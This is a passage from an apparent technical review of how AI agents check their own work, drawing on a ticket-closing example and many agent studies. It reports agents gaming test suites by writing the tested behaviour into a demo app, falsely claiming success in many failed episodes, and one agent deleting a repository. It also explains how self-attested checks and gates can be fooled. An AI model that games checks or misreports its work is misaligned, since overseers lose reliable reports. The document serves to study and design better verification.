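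| Tests first, then both can change | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

For two of the three models, fixed tests led to fewer correct functions than self-review with no tests. Similarly, in Silva and Perera's comparison on programming problems, the system that treated generated tests as the truth did worse than the model alone. An agent that cannot change a wrong test can pass it only by making the code wrong too.

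Letting the agent revise its tests creates the opposite risk, that it will change a correct test to fit faulty code. Yu and colleagues checked the failed tasks for this and for cases where the agent changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test. The two together made up only 3 to 8 per cent of failures, depending on the model. The tests generally improved over the rounds, as more of them accepted the correct implementation.

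Most of the remaining failures were what Yu and colleagues call matched failures, in which the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's hidden ones. To find out why, the researchers ran the agent's tests on the correct implementation. Some passed, so their expected results were right but they had not covered the fault. Others failed because the agent had expected the wrong behaviour. Both problems occurred with all three models. The system instructed the agent to concentrate on typical usage rather than obscure edge cases, which may have contributed to the weak tests.

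Writing the tests first would not have prevented the error in the ticket job, because an agent that had already misread the rule would have written the same assertion about 30 days and then a function to match. Writing tests first protects only against mistakes the agent makes while coding, such as typing > where it meant ≥.

### Whether agent-written tests change the outcome

If so many tests by agents are weak, an agent might do just as well without them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Six models worked on the issues through a simple harness that let them make most testing decisions. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4 per cent of the issues and solved 71.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files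 for 83.6 per cent and solved 74.4 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent.

These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of them and ran the same issues again:

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
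| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved issues was statistically significant, but this does not show that the tests were useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. All the agents could still run the projects' existing tests and try things out on the command line, so they could check their work without writing new test files. The researchers ran each instruction only once per issue, and some of the original runs used a different version of the harness. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged, but it solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

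The contents of the test files may help explain the small effect. All five models that wrote enough files to analyse used more statements that print a value than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such prints and 5 assertions per solved issue. A print statement contains no expected result, so the agent decides whether the value is right after seeing it. This is a reasonable way to explore unfamiliar code, but the agent can easily accept whatever appears. Between 51.5 and 59.7 per cent of the assertions required one exact value, and the agent needed a source for each of those values.

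### When the agent can run an external test suite

Someone other than the agent can also supply the expected results, as a finished test suite. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what agents do with one. They asked GitHub's Copilot command-line agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, moving it from React to Angular, both frameworks for web interfaces. The original program served as the specification, and 222 browser tests compared the new table's behaviour with it. The agent ran 18 times in all, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

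In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. It delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests when the researchers ran them afterwards. The agent wrote its own unit tests, but these did not use the table the way a user would. In one run it considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

In the other twelve runs, the agent could run the suite while it worked. The results showed each test's name and whether it had passed, but not the test's code. The agent used the suite in eleven of these runs, and its library scored 221 or 222 each time. In the other run it never used the suite, and its library scored 161.

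Browser tests need a page to act on, so they ran against a small demonstration application that was supposed to use the library. In 7 of the 12 runs, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration and left the matching part of the library unused or missing, so the high scores did not show that the library worked. In one of these runs, the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but still reported in its closing message that it had finished a component with sorting, selection and resizing.

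Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, the table still passed all 29 resizing tests after they disabled the library's resizing code. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run whose demonstration used its library.

The expected results in this suite were sound, because they came from the original program and a correct rebuild would have passed every test. The tests supported the claim that the demonstration behaved like the original table. But the user had asked for a library that other applications could reuse, and no test covered that. Some of the agents had been explicitly told to treat the suite as a development aid and not as the goal.

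The suite also seems to have replaced the agent's own testing. With Claude, the agent wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without the suite and none in the six runs with it. The study covers one task and one agent product with two models, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. But it does suggest that a company providing a test suite should also list the requirements the suite does not test.

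### What tests taken from code are good for

Programmers often record what a program does now and write regression tests that check for the same behaviour later, so that they catch accidental changes. In the ticket job, a test could check that the function closes a ticket at 31 days and leaves one open at 29. It would fail if somebody later reversed the comparison while rewriting the function. Programmers can write such a test without a specification, as long as the program's present behaviour is worth keeping.

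As Konstantinou and colleagues point out, tests of this kind rest on the assumption that the code is correct, so they cannot reveal a fault it already contains. The first time such a test passes, the result is therefore no evidence that the program follows the company's rule. Once the code changes, the test can show only whether the behaviour has stayed the same.

Tests that take their expected results from the code's own output can be much more useful if the agent records that output before editing the code. Suppose the company has a slow but trusted function for selecting overdue tickets and asks the agent to make it faster. The old function's answers are a good source of expected results for the new version, but answers recorded from the new version can't show whether the edit changed the results.

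A regression test can also preserve a fault, because the next agent to work on the function may mistake the test for the company's policy and undo a correction. A comment such as "records current behaviour, not confirmed against the rule" would warn that agent.

### Comparing the sources

The table shows what each source would tell a tester about a ticket with no reply for exactly 30 days.

| Source | Expected result at 30 days | Main weakness |
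|---|---|---|
| The agent's finished code | Stays open | Repeats any fault in the code |
| The task text | Closes, if the tester reads it correctly | Open to misreading, and silent on unstated cases |
| A worked example | Closes, if the company gave an example at 30 days | Covers only the inputs shown |
| An invariant | Often none | Wrong work can satisfy it |
| A reference implementation | Whatever the older program does | Its faults become expected results |
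| A person who knows the policy | Closes | Takes time, and people overlook cases too |

The task text is the natural starting point because it is nearly always available. The tester, which could be the same model or a separate checker, should preferably read it in a fresh conversation, without the code. If the text doesn't give an expected result, the tester should record that it found none, because a guess can cause a false alarm, as it did with column 0.

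Worked examples are harder to misread than a general rule. A 2024 study by Mathews and Nagappan, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that models wrote better programs when given test cases along with the problem description. BACE used the examples in the task to keep wrong programs and wrong tests from confirming each other. But examples tend to show typical cases and leave out boundary cases, where interpretations of a rule differ.

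An invariant is a property that should hold for every input, for example that sorting a list never changes its length. The tester does not have to know the exact answer for any input, so a program can check the property on thousands of random ones. In Haeri and Ghelichi's study, a tester that used this method without the rules detected 28 of the 30 faulty programs, far more than the 18 detected with the edge-case instruction. However, 2 of its 15 sets of properties rejected the correct program because the tester had invented a rule that the Roman numeral IIII is invalid. A true invariant can also miss the fault. In the ticket job, if one ticket closes, every ticket that has waited longer should close too, but this holds for both d ≥ 30 and d > 30.

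A reference implementation is another program that already does the job, such as an older version or an established library. It can supply an exact answer for any input, including those that no document mentions. Running it is much safer than guessing what it would do. When Haeri and Ghelichi used established Python libraries as the standard, testers without the rules wrongly rejected correct code 68 per cent of the time on standard-library functions and 100 per cent of the time on a set of packaging tools. But the reference may itself be wrong. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the agent was supposed to reproduce any bug in the original table as part of the specification. This makes sense for a faithful port, but not if the company wants a replacement because the old program closes the wrong tickets.

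A person can settle questions that the other sources can't. Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks needed only about five rules each, and a model could draft most of them. But it tended to leave out the rules that caught the faults, and writing those required someone who knew how the program should treat unusual inputs. A person's time is therefore best spent on cases where plausible readings of the task give different results. Asking the company about a ticket at exactly 30 days would have shown that the 14 tickets should close, while asking about one at 60 days would have achieved nothing, because it would close under either reading.

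The agent can only ask that question if it notices that the wording can be read two ways. It is more likely to notice if it has to write down a source for every expected result. To write "closes at 30 days, because the request says '30 days or more'", the agent has to go back to the company's wording. If it writes "stays open at 30 days, because the function returns no", anyone who reads the test can see that nobody has yet compared the function with the rule.

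## Checking the environment, not the agent's account of it

Even a correct expected result is of little use if the agent compares it with something it wrote itself. In the ticket job, suppose the agent rereads the company's wording and expects every ticket that has gone 30 days or more without a reply to be closed. It then finds "closed all overdue tickets" in its own working notes and counts this as confirmation. Because it never looked at the tickets themselves, it misses the 14 that are still open.

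Agents produce many such records while they work. An agent may tick off an item on a to-do list, write a line to a log file, or set a field called `overdue_closed` to "yes". These records help it keep track of a long job, but they change only when the agent changes them, whatever happens to the tickets.

An honest agent is more likely to write "closed all overdue tickets" when it has closed them, so the line is some evidence that they are closed. Rereading the line is a ritual check that adds no further evidence.

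### When the subject supplies the answer

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint on software that runs agents, defines this kind of check. A check on a subject s reads some value f(s) and applies a criterion Q to it. The check is self-attested if s can control what f returns, whether or not s has the property that Q should test. In the ticket job, the subject is the agent and its work, f reads the field `overdue_closed`, and Q accepts "yes". The agent can set the field to "yes" while all 226 tickets are open.

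Such a check is unsound. Q must accept some value, or the check would never pass anything. A subject that lacks the property can supply that value, and the check will pass even though the property does not hold.

Some faulty work will therefore always pass, even under a stricter criterion. The company could require the field to list the ticket numbers and when each ticket was closed, but an agent that controls the field can write those too.

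The proof does not show how often faulty work passes. This may be rare if the agent is careful and honest, but the false pass rate then depends entirely on those qualities, and someone who already knew enough about them would have little need for the check.

### A record of which gate ran

Bhardwaj and colleagues found three self-attested checks in their own software. In their system, an agent attempts a task and a separate program, the gate, accepts or rejects the result. A ledger records each verdict and the gate that issued it. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable.

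The function that recorded a gate's identity first read it from the gate itself, although according to its documentation the harness worked out the identity and the gate never supplied it. Any gate could therefore have identified itself in the ledger as one of the standard gates shipped with the software. Its verdict might still have been genuine, but a reader could not have relied on the ledger to find out which gate had given it. The fingerprints protect an entry only after it is in the ledger, so they would have preserved the false identity.

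The harness had to look up the gate to run it, so it already had the gate's identity. The repaired function uses that information. The paper's general advice is to "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself".

Another of the three checks required every accepted result to come with a reason. It called the text object's own method for stripping blank space, then tested whether any text was left. Python lets a programmer define an object with its own version of that method, so an empty reason could return "looks-fine" and pass. The repaired check uses Python's built-in method, which the object cannot replace.

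Reviewers easily miss such faults because the line of code looks the same whether the value comes from the harness or from the subject. To catch one, they have to trace the value back to whatever set it. Two commercial coding agents found the three faults while auditing a release, and the researchers reproduced each one by hand. The faults were in parts of the system that share no code, but three are too few to tell how common the problem is.

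### Values the agent can set only by doing the work

A better check in the ticket job would search the ticket system for open tickets with no reply for 30 days or more. The agent cannot make that search come back empty by editing its notes, but it could by replying to every overdue ticket without closing any, because each reply would restart the 30 days. The company can catch this by saving the numbers of the 226 tickets before the run and checking afterwards whether those tickets are closed.

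The agent also sets each ticket's status to "closed". Setting that status is what closes a ticket, so the field is good evidence that the ticket is closed. The field is only self-attested evidence that somebody has solved the customer's problem, because the agent can close a ticket without solving anything. Whether a field is safe to rely on depends on the claim, so someone has to write down the claim before sorting fields into safe and unsafe ones.

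*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for agents in regulated work such as lending. A program that checks an agent's action may read only attested fields, which the infrastructure produces and the agent cannot write. A check on any other field shows only that the agent agrees with itself. For example, one of the rules for a credit agent forbids it to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can't settle this by looking up the field, because the agent writes the field and the lookup would only repeat its claim that it had consent. Rhodes's system, COVER, sends such a rule to a judge instead. A program could settle it only if the evidence came from a source the agent cannot write to, such as a form that the customer submits directly.

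Taken literally, the attested-fields rule would also exclude a ticket's status, because the agent writes it. The definition in *Bounded Loops* is more exact here, since it depends on whether the agent can set the value without making the claim true. The attested-fields rule is easier to apply, however, because a designer can often just check the agent's permissions. The permissions need careful checking, because a coding agent with a command line can often edit the log files and test reports on its machine, even if another program wrote them.

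Rhodes tested COVER on 73 conditions taken from the rules of one deployed credit agent, using 36 invented records of its actions. Four language models first judged which conditions a program could settle. Of the 24 that required judgment, they wrongly assigned between 29 and 71 per cent to a program, depending on the model. When all four agreed that a program could settle a condition, they were right 83 per cent of the time. COVER was right 85 per cent of the time, but it assigned only 20 conditions to programs, while the four models agreed on assigning 41.

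COVER applies other tests besides its rule on attested fields, so these figures do not measure the effect of that rule alone. The published algorithm also softens the rule by requiring only that a chosen share of the values be attested. If that share is 90 per cent, for example, a check could read nine values from the infrastructure and one from the agent, and the agent's value could still decide the outcome.

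### Return values and exit codes

When an agent calls a tool, the tool returns a value. A program that has finished also gives an exit code, which by convention is 0 if the program reports no error. Both are usually better evidence than the agent's notes, because the tool produces them. But they show only that a call ran, which doesn't mean the task is done.

In the ticket job, the ticket system returned "success" for each of the 212 closures. The agent sent no request about the other 14 tickets, so no return value could have covered them. The table ranks these return values alongside other things the agent could read.

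| What the agent reads | What sets it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Its note, "closed all overdue tickets" | The agent | The agent wrote the note |
| Exit code 0 from the agent's own script | A script that the agent controls | The script ended without reporting an error |
| "Success" for each closure | The ticket system | The system accepted 212 requests |
| The status of those 212 tickets | The ticket system, at the agent's request | The 212 tickets are closed |
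| A search for open tickets at 30 days or more | The ticket system | Whether any overdue ticket is still open |

Even the search in the last row depends on the action if the agent reuses its faulty filter of "more than 30 days".

An agent can write a script that ignores every error and finishes with exit code 0, so the exit code, like a note, can be just the agent's own claim. Using a fake tool in place of a real one creates the same problem. The third fault that Bhardwaj and colleagues found was in an installer test that replaced the real Python interpreter with a fake one that always returned exit code 0. The test passed, but users got an error because the real interpreter refuses such an installation on many systems. After the researchers rewrote the test to check where the installer tried to put its files, five of its seven cases failed on the old installer.

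A record that an attempt took place can also be wrong. In the same system, one task used up all its attempts on every run because the harness did not pass the agent program a setting it needed, so the program exited each time without doing anything. The log showed an agent that had tried four times and failed.

A robot can fail at a task even when the code controlling it runs without errors. In *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra ran 2,167 programs to move a simulated robot, and only 10 of them returned an error, but it failed in 20 of 75 attempts. Claude Opus 5, in the benchmark's own harness, got errors from under 3 per cent of its programs but failed in 38 of 75 attempts.

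Some return values contain a measurement. The robot interface in this benchmark reports the position the arm actually reached, and the instructions tell the agent to trust this over the position it commanded. This measures the arm, but the task concerns the objects. In 122 of the 491 failed attempts across all nine configurations, the robot reached the right area but did not complete the step there, or completed it and later undid it.

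### How much a claim of success is worth

A check based only on an agent's closing message can be no more reliable than that message. Researchers can measure how reliable these messages are in robot simulators, because a simulator tracks the position of every object and can hide the score from the agent. The same question of reliability applies to coding agents' written reports.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 robot tasks, such as setting a table or lining up dominoes, with 13 different ways of commanding the robot. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1 per cent of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9 per cent. These figures come from 390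 episodes per agent, with one layout of each task.

*CodeActionBench* also compared claims with a hidden verifier's results, on 25 tasks with three attempts at each. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the published rates.

| Benchmark and agent | Failed runs that ended in a success claim | Successful runs that ended in one | L of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | About 100% | 1.2 |
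| RUIBench, Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | About 100% | 1.4 |
| CodeActionBench, Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 15.0% (3 of 20) | 98.2% | 6.5 |
| CodeActionBench, Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 34.2% (13 of 38) | 97.3% | 2.8 |
| CodeActionBench, Claude Code with Opus 5 | 26.8% (11 of 41) | 88.2% | 3.3 |

In RUIBench, an agent's claim that it had completed a task was almost no evidence that it had. Claude Code succeeded in about 70 per cent of these episodes overall, and in 74 per cent of those where it claimed completion. For Codex, the figures were about 72 and 78 per cent.

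The rates in CodeActionBench are lower partly because the denominator includes attempts that hit a limit before the agent could claim anything. Among failed attempts that ended in an explicit claim, the claim was false in 3 of 17 for GPT-6 Astra, 13 of 27 for Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness, and 11 of 23 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. All three attempts at a task used the same scene, so a few awkward scenes could account for much of the difference between agents.

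GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex in both benchmarks, yet its rate of false claims was almost five times as high in RUIBench. One possible reason is that episodes end differently. In CodeActionBench, the agent answers yes or no to whether the task succeeded, while in RUIBench it has separate commands for completing a task and giving up. An agent may be more willing to admit failure when it has to answer the question. The tasks, robots and tools also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation, but it does show that a model's rate of false claims in one setting may not hold in another.

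### Whether the agent could have known

An agent may falsely claim success because it lacked evidence or because it had the evidence and did not use it. In RUIBench, the agent automatically received new images from all cameras after every reply that moved an arm. Bai and colleagues later gave GPT-6 Astra the task and the last of these images in a fresh conversation, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. On a set of 23 tasks, GPT-6 Astra recognised the failure behind 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's.

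In one episode, Codex had to line up dominoes so that a pendulum would knock them all over and ring a bell. Codex mentioned in its closing report that a domino had fallen, but declared the task complete. The judge, which was the same model, saw the fallen domino in the same image and concluded that it broke the chain.

The judge also accepted 95.4 per cent of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7 per cent of Codex's. It was about 3.2 times as likely to accept a true completion as a false one for Claude Code, and about 5.2 times as likely for Codex. The researchers left out six tasks whose outcome was hard to see in a final image and one that neither agent solved, so failures were probably less visible across all 30 tasks than these figures suggest.

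On the same 23 tasks, Claude Code made 69.7 per cent of its false claims without first making another observation, and Codex 92.1 per cent. The agents may still have seen the result, since images had arrived after the last movement. Asking them to take one more picture might sometimes help, but often they already had a picture that showed the failure.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored the state of the world and the agent's report separately. Agents moved through simulated houses, saw only camera images and had to end each of 1,000 episodes with a report. The researchers withheld any message that an action had worked, because an agent could otherwise give a correct report by repeating the message. GPT-5.4 gave a false report in 54.0 per cent of all its episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9 per cent. (The rates for the other two benchmarks are shares of failed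 runs, so they are not directly comparable.)

Chen and colleagues also measured how much progress the agent had made when it falsely reported success. Across ten models, 65 to 88 per cent of these reports came at zero progress, meaning that the agent had not moved closer to its target or changed anything relevant, so it was not misjudging a near miss. It may have misunderstood the scene completely, or it may use "success" as a default way to end an episode. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, and requiring the agent to give a report may itself produce some false ones.

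Other agents completed the task but did not report it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it kept acting until it ran out of steps. An evaluator who read only its reports would have missed about half of its successes.

### Better feedback on single actions

More informative return values helped only partly in tests by Chen and colleagues, who told the agent after each action whether an object had been too far away or something had blocked its path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its rate of false reports fell by 9.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and it reached the goal and reported correctly only 0.9 points more often. GPT-5.4 still gave false reports in more than half of its episodes.

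Bai and colleagues went a step further and had a program check each grasp and each placement from camera measurements and the robot's state. These checks agreed with human labels in 88.6 per cent of 149 cases. In the comparison, each version ran for 60 episodes:

| Version | Failed episodes | Ended in a claim of completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 |
| The agent learns which actions failed | 16 | 13 |
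| The program also retries them | 20 | 15 |

The counts, worked out from the published percentages, are too small to show whether the checks reduced false claims. The retries recovered a failed grasp in only 2 of 32 cases. Even perfect checks of this kind would miss some failures, because a robot can grasp every domino and stand it upright but leave the dominoes too far apart to knock each other over.

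## What makes a second look independent of the action

An agent can look at the environment itself and still repeat its mistake. In the ticket job, suppose the agent ignores its notes and searches the ticket system for overdue tickets that are still open. It copies the condition from the function it has just written:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM tickets
WHERE status = 'open' AND days_without_reply > 30;
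```

The search returns 0. That is an accurate count of the tickets that match it, but the search is based on the same misreading as the function, so it misses the same 14 tickets.

A re-observation is a new look at the environment after an action to see whether the action had its effect. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports that checking the final state reduced agents' incorrect closing claims by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The improvement was about 52 points when an action had only partly worked and the agent overstated the result, though that figure comes from only 27 pairs. One GPT model did not improve, apparently because it already reported cautiously. An agent that designs its own re-observation, as in the ticket job, may benefit much less.

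### A definition and an everyday test

A re-observation is independent of the action if, for a given claim and a given environment state, its result does not vary with what the agent believed or intended. Writing o for the observation, s for the state, c for the claim and b for the agent's beliefs and intentions, this means

P(o | s, c, b) = P(o | s, c)

After the ticket job, 14 overdue tickets are open. The agent's search for them returns 0 if it believes the rule is "more than 30 days" and 14 if it believes the rule is "30 days or more". The result depends on the agent's belief even though the tickets are the same, so the search is not independent.

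Under this definition, an independent check can still make mistakes. A search that randomly misses one ticket in a hundred is independent if its misses are unrelated to how the agent read the rule.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, also requires the expected result to be independent. A search for overdue tickets uses the same condition to find tickets and to decide which ones count as overdue, so a mistake in that condition corrupts both the observation and the expected result.

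Bhardwaj and colleagues use "independent" in a narrower sense. Their checker must be separate from the agent, not read the agent's transcript, and be somewhere the agent cannot write to. A designer can confirm all this before the run starts. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues state that meeting these conditions does not make the agent's and checker's errors uncorrelated. A separate, protected program that also searched for tickets over 30 days would meet their definition and still miss the 14 tickets.

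Nobody can rerun a job with the agent holding different beliefs, so a more practical test is to ask whether the second look would give a different result if the action had done nothing or had done the wrong thing. If the 212 closures had silently failed, the agent's search would have returned 212, so the search can detect an action that did nothing. But it returns 0 whether the agent followed the right rule or the wrong one.

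An action that does nothing is usually the easier kind of failure to notice, because almost any look at the environment would reveal that nothing had changed. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses the term "false return" for a command that reports success without doing what the agent requested. This can happen when a program asks for confirmation but its input is closed, so it receives an end-of-file signal instead of an answer. The tool result does not show this.

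An action that changes the wrong thing is harder to detect than one that changes nothing. *As Expected?* (2026), which compares agents' expectations with what they observe after each action, classifies failed actions as the easy cases because they leave the environment unchanged. A successful action changes something, but it may not be what the agent expected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent.

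### Reusing the action's filter

The agent's search fails because it reuses the filter that selected the tickets for closing. To repair it, the agent should go back to the company's words, "no reply for 30 days or more", and write a new condition from them:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM tickets
WHERE status = 'open' AND days_without_reply >= 30;
```

This search returns 14 tickets. But an agent that misread the rule once may misread it again, so a search with no threshold is safer. If the agent lists all open tickets with the longest wait first, the top 14 show a wait of 30 days. Anyone who compares that list with the company's request will see the disputed cases.

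Both searches should count the days up to the date of the run. If they counted up to the next day instead, the 14 tickets would have gone 31 days without a reply, so even the faulty search would find them. The correct search would also raise false alarms by returning tickets that had reached only 29 days during the run.

An empty list of overdue tickets supports the claim that the agent closed every ticket it should have closed, but it may also have closed others. Suppose a different agent counts the days since each ticket was opened instead of the days since the last reply. It closes all 226 overdue tickets and another 164 old tickets that customers and staff are still discussing. To catch this, the company needs to search for tickets that were closed during the run although their last reply was less than 30 days old. The search should use reply dates from a copy saved before the run, because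 closing a ticket may add an automatic message.

| Search | Agent that used "more than 30" | Agent that counted from the opening date | Correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, more than 30 days without a reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open, 30 days or more without a reply | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed during the run, less than 30 days without a reply | 0 | 164 | 0 |

A filter can also hide faults when only the checker uses it. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a program that looked for invented legal citations using a search pattern built from its own list of genuine references. When a document cited an invented case from a series of law reports not on the list, the program never examined the citation and passed the document.

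In physical work, a wrong calibration can play the same part as a wrong filter. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had an agent write instructions for a machine that builds mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. Each pair of layers had to be 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent received deposition rates from the laboratory's records, 0.04711 nanometres per second for ruthenium and 0.04030 for carbon, which give times of 31.26 and 133.44 seconds. An agent could "check" these times by multiplying them by the rates:

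0.04711 × 31.26 + 0.04030 × 133.44 ≈ 6.85

The calculation multiplies by the same rates that the agent divided by to get the times, so it returns the target thickness even if the rates are wrong. The researchers instead measured the finished mirrors with X-rays, which give the thickness of the repeating pair without using the deposition rates. With the original rates, the thickness was off by 20 per cent. After the agent received measurements and revised its instructions, the error fell to 2.26 per cent and then to 0.79 per cent, both within the 3 per cent limit the researchers had set in advance. The experiment covers only one pair of materials, one target thickness and one machine, but the circular calculation would fail in the same way with any others.

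### Reusing an identifier

Suppose a company asks an agent to change the delivery address for Anna Berg's latest order. The agent searches for her name, finds two customers and picks the wrong one, number 4417. It changes the address, then fetches customer 4417 and sees the new address. This check would catch a change that had not gone through, but not the wrong choice of customer, because the agent uses the same number both times. To catch that, the agent should start again from something in the request, such as the order number, and see which address the company's system will print on the parcel.

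Looking up only the identifier that a tool returns can also miss a duplicate. Suppose an agent sends a request to create an invoice, gets no response, sends it again and receives the number 902. Fetching invoice 902 shows a correct invoice. But if the first request went through, the customer also has invoice 901, and only a search of all the customer's recent invoices will show both. The software on Penkov and colleagues' machine lowers this risk by automatically repeating only read commands after a lost connection. A command that changes something may have run before its response was lost, so the agent has to check the machine's state before trying again.

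Similarly, an agent may edit a settings file and reread it from the same path while the program loads its settings from another directory. Reading the settings from the running program would expose the mistake.

### Looking only at what the action touched

If the agent retrieves only the 212 tickets it closed, it won't see the 14 it missed or any ticket it changed by accident.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls it a silent failure when an action takes effect differently from what the agent intended, and notes that a test will pass if it does not cover the damaged part. For example, an agent that replaces "Berg" with "Bergman" throughout a customer file also turns the city of Bergen into "Bergmanen". If the agent then checks only the surname in Anna Berg's record, the check will pass.

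The remedy is to compare more of the environment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, compares the whole final database with a prepared correct version in each of its 507 cases. This comparison can catch changes to the wrong order, duplicate tickets and wrong ticket statuses, while letting agents do the work in any sequence. A company seldom has a correct final database to compare with, but it can save a copy before the run and list every difference afterwards. In the ticket job, the list should show 226 tickets changing to "closed" and no other changes to tickets, but it shows 212.

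On a live system, the list will also include other people's changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes this point about its own test on GitHub, where reading a title back showed the current title but not which request had changed it. A log that records who made each change helps separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, provided the agent cannot edit it.

An agent that repairs one fault may also fail to look for a second. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired realistic business software in which the researchers had planted faults. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 attempts. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those attempts, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Some of these agents may have looked only at the fault they had just repaired.

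### Using the same session or helper function

A database can show a session its own changes before they become permanent. Suppose the agent closes the 226 overdue tickets inside a transaction, a group of changes that other users cannot see until the session commits them. A search in the same session shows the tickets as closed. If the session ends without a commit, the database discards the changes and all the tickets remain open. The agent can avoid this mistake by searching over a new connection.

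An agent that uses the same helper function to write and to read can miss that function's errors. Suppose an agent books a winter meeting for 14:00 in Oslo, and its helper function wrongly saves the time as 14:00 UTC, which is 15:00 in Oslo. When the agent reads the entry back, the function makes the same mistake in reverse and displays 14:00, but everyone invited sees 15:00. The agent would have seen the error if it had opened the calendar as one of the participants.

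An example from Luo and colleagues shows the benefit of checking with a different tool. An agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start, with its own small parser for the database's address. The parser read "db:5432", the host and port, as the database's name. A check that used the same parser would probably have repeated the mistake, but this one tried to connect with the standard database client, which reported that no database called "db:5432" existed.

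Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested a general instruction of this kind, which told agents to run the finished work through its intended interface, inspect the output and repair any defects. Putting it in the system prompt raised the average success rate by 3.3 percentage points on a set of command-line tasks and 3.9 points on a set of software repairs. When it was in the user's message instead, the rates changed by +1.2 and −1.1 points, so the instruction helps only slightly at best.

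The instruction also did harm in one run. The agent deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which removed the script that deployed new code. It rebuilt the repository but still failed. The same model had passed without the instruction. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore requires checks to be read-only, so that an agent can repeat them without side effects.

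Stale copies can also mislead an agent. The list of active alarms on Penkov and colleagues' machine keeps its entries until an operator resets it, so it shows only that an alarm has occurred since the last reset.

### Looking before the effect can fail

Fu and colleagues built a variant of one of their tasks in which no repair could last. A process outside the agent's reach put the fault back into the database about once a second, and the agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault. They ran one configuration 17 times each on the original task and the variant.

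On the original task, the agent repaired the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 runs. On the variant, it reported the fault as resolved in 11 runs and as unresolved in 6. Before each of the 11 false reports, the agent had made a test write to the database, and the write had succeeded in the gap before the fault returned.

The agent had looked at the real database and correctly reported what it saw, but the timing of its look depended on the action. The database is most likely to work right after a repair, even if only briefly. If the agent had repeated the test write several times a second for a few seconds, it would very probably have hit the fault.

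If the two versions of the task were the only possibilities, a report of "resolved" would have a likelihood ratio of 1/(11/17), or about 1.5. Fu and colleagues present the experiment as evidence about their own verifier, which rejected all 11 false reports. The experiment used one configuration on a specially modified task, so it cannot show how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work.

The benchmark's regular tasks provide broader evidence that repairs often fail later. After the agent finishes, the verifier sends fresh traffic to the software for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to check whether the repair lasts. Across 3,000 attempts, there were 782 failures in which the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756 failures, some of which were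 also among the 782, the service had not recovered under continuing traffic when the agent declared the job complete.

Waiting longer is not enough. In 340 attempts, the agent had carried out the full reference repair but the service had not recovered. Most of these services did not recover during the verifier's three minutes either, because backlogs or damaged records from the original fault remained. Within the same task, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that waited five minutes or more, by an average of 20 percentage points. Waiting may not have caused the failures, since an agent in difficulty will probably stay longer. But some agents used the extra time to make further changes and undid a good repair. It is better to leave the repair alone while traffic or a restart tests it.

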